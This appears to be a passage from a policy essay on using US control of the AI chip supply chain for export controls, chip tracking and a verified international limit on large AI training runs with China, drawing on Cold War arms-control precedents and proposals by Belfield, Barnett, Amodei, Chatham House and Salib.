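From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargoes through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It limited the performance of computers that could be sold to the Soviet bloc and raised the limits as machines aged, much like the sliding scale that Sullivan later rejected. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, which had come out in the middle of the decade, and their first copies appeared in 1972. In the 1980s Western specialists still commonly put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind, or more. The embargo was only one cause of this lag. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable parts, and their customers could seldom go elsewhere. China has competitive private companies and makes much of the world's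 electronics, so it is much better placed to catch up than the Soviet Union was.

The Soviet lag in computing didn't prevent arms control, mainly because the treaties limited missiles, in which the two sides were roughly equal. Bargaining was harder when it involved the American lead in technology. At Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev would accept deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if Reagan confined his missile-defence programme to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the talks broke down. The two leaders signed a narrower treaty on medium-range missiles the following year, after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits on missile defence.

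### How a narrow supply chain helps inspectors

The concentration of chip production that lets a government deny chips to a rival could also help both of them enforce a limit on AI. The physical properties of compute that Sastry and colleagues describe are as useful for inspections as for export controls. An agreement to limit AI is worth little if either side can secretly fill a data centre with chips, which is much harder if only a few factories make them and all of them report their sales.

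*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, interprets the October 2022 export controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime for AI chips. He notes that each dual-use good covered by international nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Under the agreement, a country could buy large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation.

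The scheme would start with a registry of chips, and reports from six companies might be enough to build it. Audits would come next, followed by features built into the chips. One such feature checks location by sending a chip a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Another would stop or slow a chip unless it regularly received a signed permission. This could also make it less risky to sell chips in exchange for a promise, because the seller could switch them off if the buyer broke it. China would probably object, since its regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20.

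Belfield expects critics to call the agreement unfair and hostile to China. He replies that the present controls cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would give it a way to regain access. Even so, he thinks an inspection agency would probably begin without China. China stayed outside the NPT for more than twenty years and joined in 1992, as one of the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. It may likewise join an AI agreement only if it gets the same rights as the United States.

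In September 2024, Belfield assumed that chip smuggling was small in scale, but smuggled chips have since supplied perhaps a third of China's compute. Inspectors would have to find those chips as well as track new ones.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The regime he wants to keep possible would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the limit. Governments would verify each other's compliance. People could still run existing models. Barnett focuses on training because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would therefore have to watch even small clusters.

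He calls the concentration of the supply chain "a governance asset" and recommends controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it. If many more countries made advanced chips, governments would find new chips substantially harder to track, and the spread would be difficult to reverse. If they could no longer track new chips at all, the regime would become infeasible. More efficient algorithms worry him even more, because nobody can take back a published method and each one reduces the number of chips a forbidden training run needs.

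Equipment controls may partly defeat this purpose by giving China a reason to build its own supply chain. An agreement would still be possible, since China's advanced production is concentrated in a few companies, such as SMIC and CXMT. But inspectors would need China's consent to count the chips these companies make, whereas the records of Nvidia, TSMC and the foreign memory makers already reveal a lot about what China has. A verified limit is therefore probably easier to set up now than it will be in 2030, which gives even a confident leader a reason to negotiate early.

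### Three uses of the lead

The United States could use its lead to give its own developers time for safety work, to win concessions on other issues, or to get China to accept a limit that binds both countries.

Amodei wants to use democracies' lead over China for safety. He proposes that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or China would overtake them.

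This makes a longer lead more valuable. If American developers are nine months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue as before, the Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts 18 months. A 24-month lead would last four years. The real figures might be higher, because Chinese developers copy many American methods and would have fewer to copy.

Amodei therefore wants to slow China down as well. In his September essay he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In January he had argued that China was several years behind in making leading chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He would support a pause only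 as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants to widen the American lead over China but eventually wants its cooperation too. The objection is serious because Amodei's plan would weaken China first and then ask it to trust that the United States wouldn't take advantage. A supporter could reply that China has little reason to accept limits while it expects to catch up. That is a good argument for being able to restrict China's access to chips, but that ability helps negotiations only if China can get the restrictions lifted by agreeing to limits.

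The Trump administration has used chips more for bargaining. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both recent administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or trade. It argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are weakening the chokepoint, and that sudden changes in American policy make it hard for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to plan. It recommends that the United States and its partners combine export controls with limits on large training runs, the use of finished models and cloud access.

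If the United States sells chips to get rare earths, it can't later offer the same chips in exchange for limits on AI. The bills before Congress would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months. A ban would make the American threat to withhold those chips more credible, but while it lasted the president couldn't offer them in return for Chinese restraint.

Chatham House also wants friendly countries to diversify their AI infrastructure so that no single actor controls every layer. This would protect them from reversals in US policy. If the diversification extended to making advanced chips, it would also weaken the concentration that Barnett wants to preserve.

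Salib argues that the United States must be prepared to use its lead, through the threat of "throttling," to get China to accept a deal that limits both sides. Such a deal wouldn't have to freeze the ratio of compute. Suppose the two governments banned any training run above 10²⁶ operations. China has enough chips to attempt a run of that size, so developers in both countries could train equally large models, and China wouldn't be stuck in second place at the frontier. The United States would still have about seven times as many chips for running those models across its economy, but it would have to give up training larger ones. It would probably agree to that only if its leaders feared the models themselves as well as China.

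Both governments would also have to accept inspections, perhaps even of military data centres. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today, but might if they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe.

Inspections would also reduce the commitment problem that Powell describes. If inspectors could detect a forbidden training run within a month, neither side could gain more than about a month's advantage before the other responded, so neither would have much reason to act first. This protection would fail if AI improved itself so quickly that a month's lead could change the balance of power.
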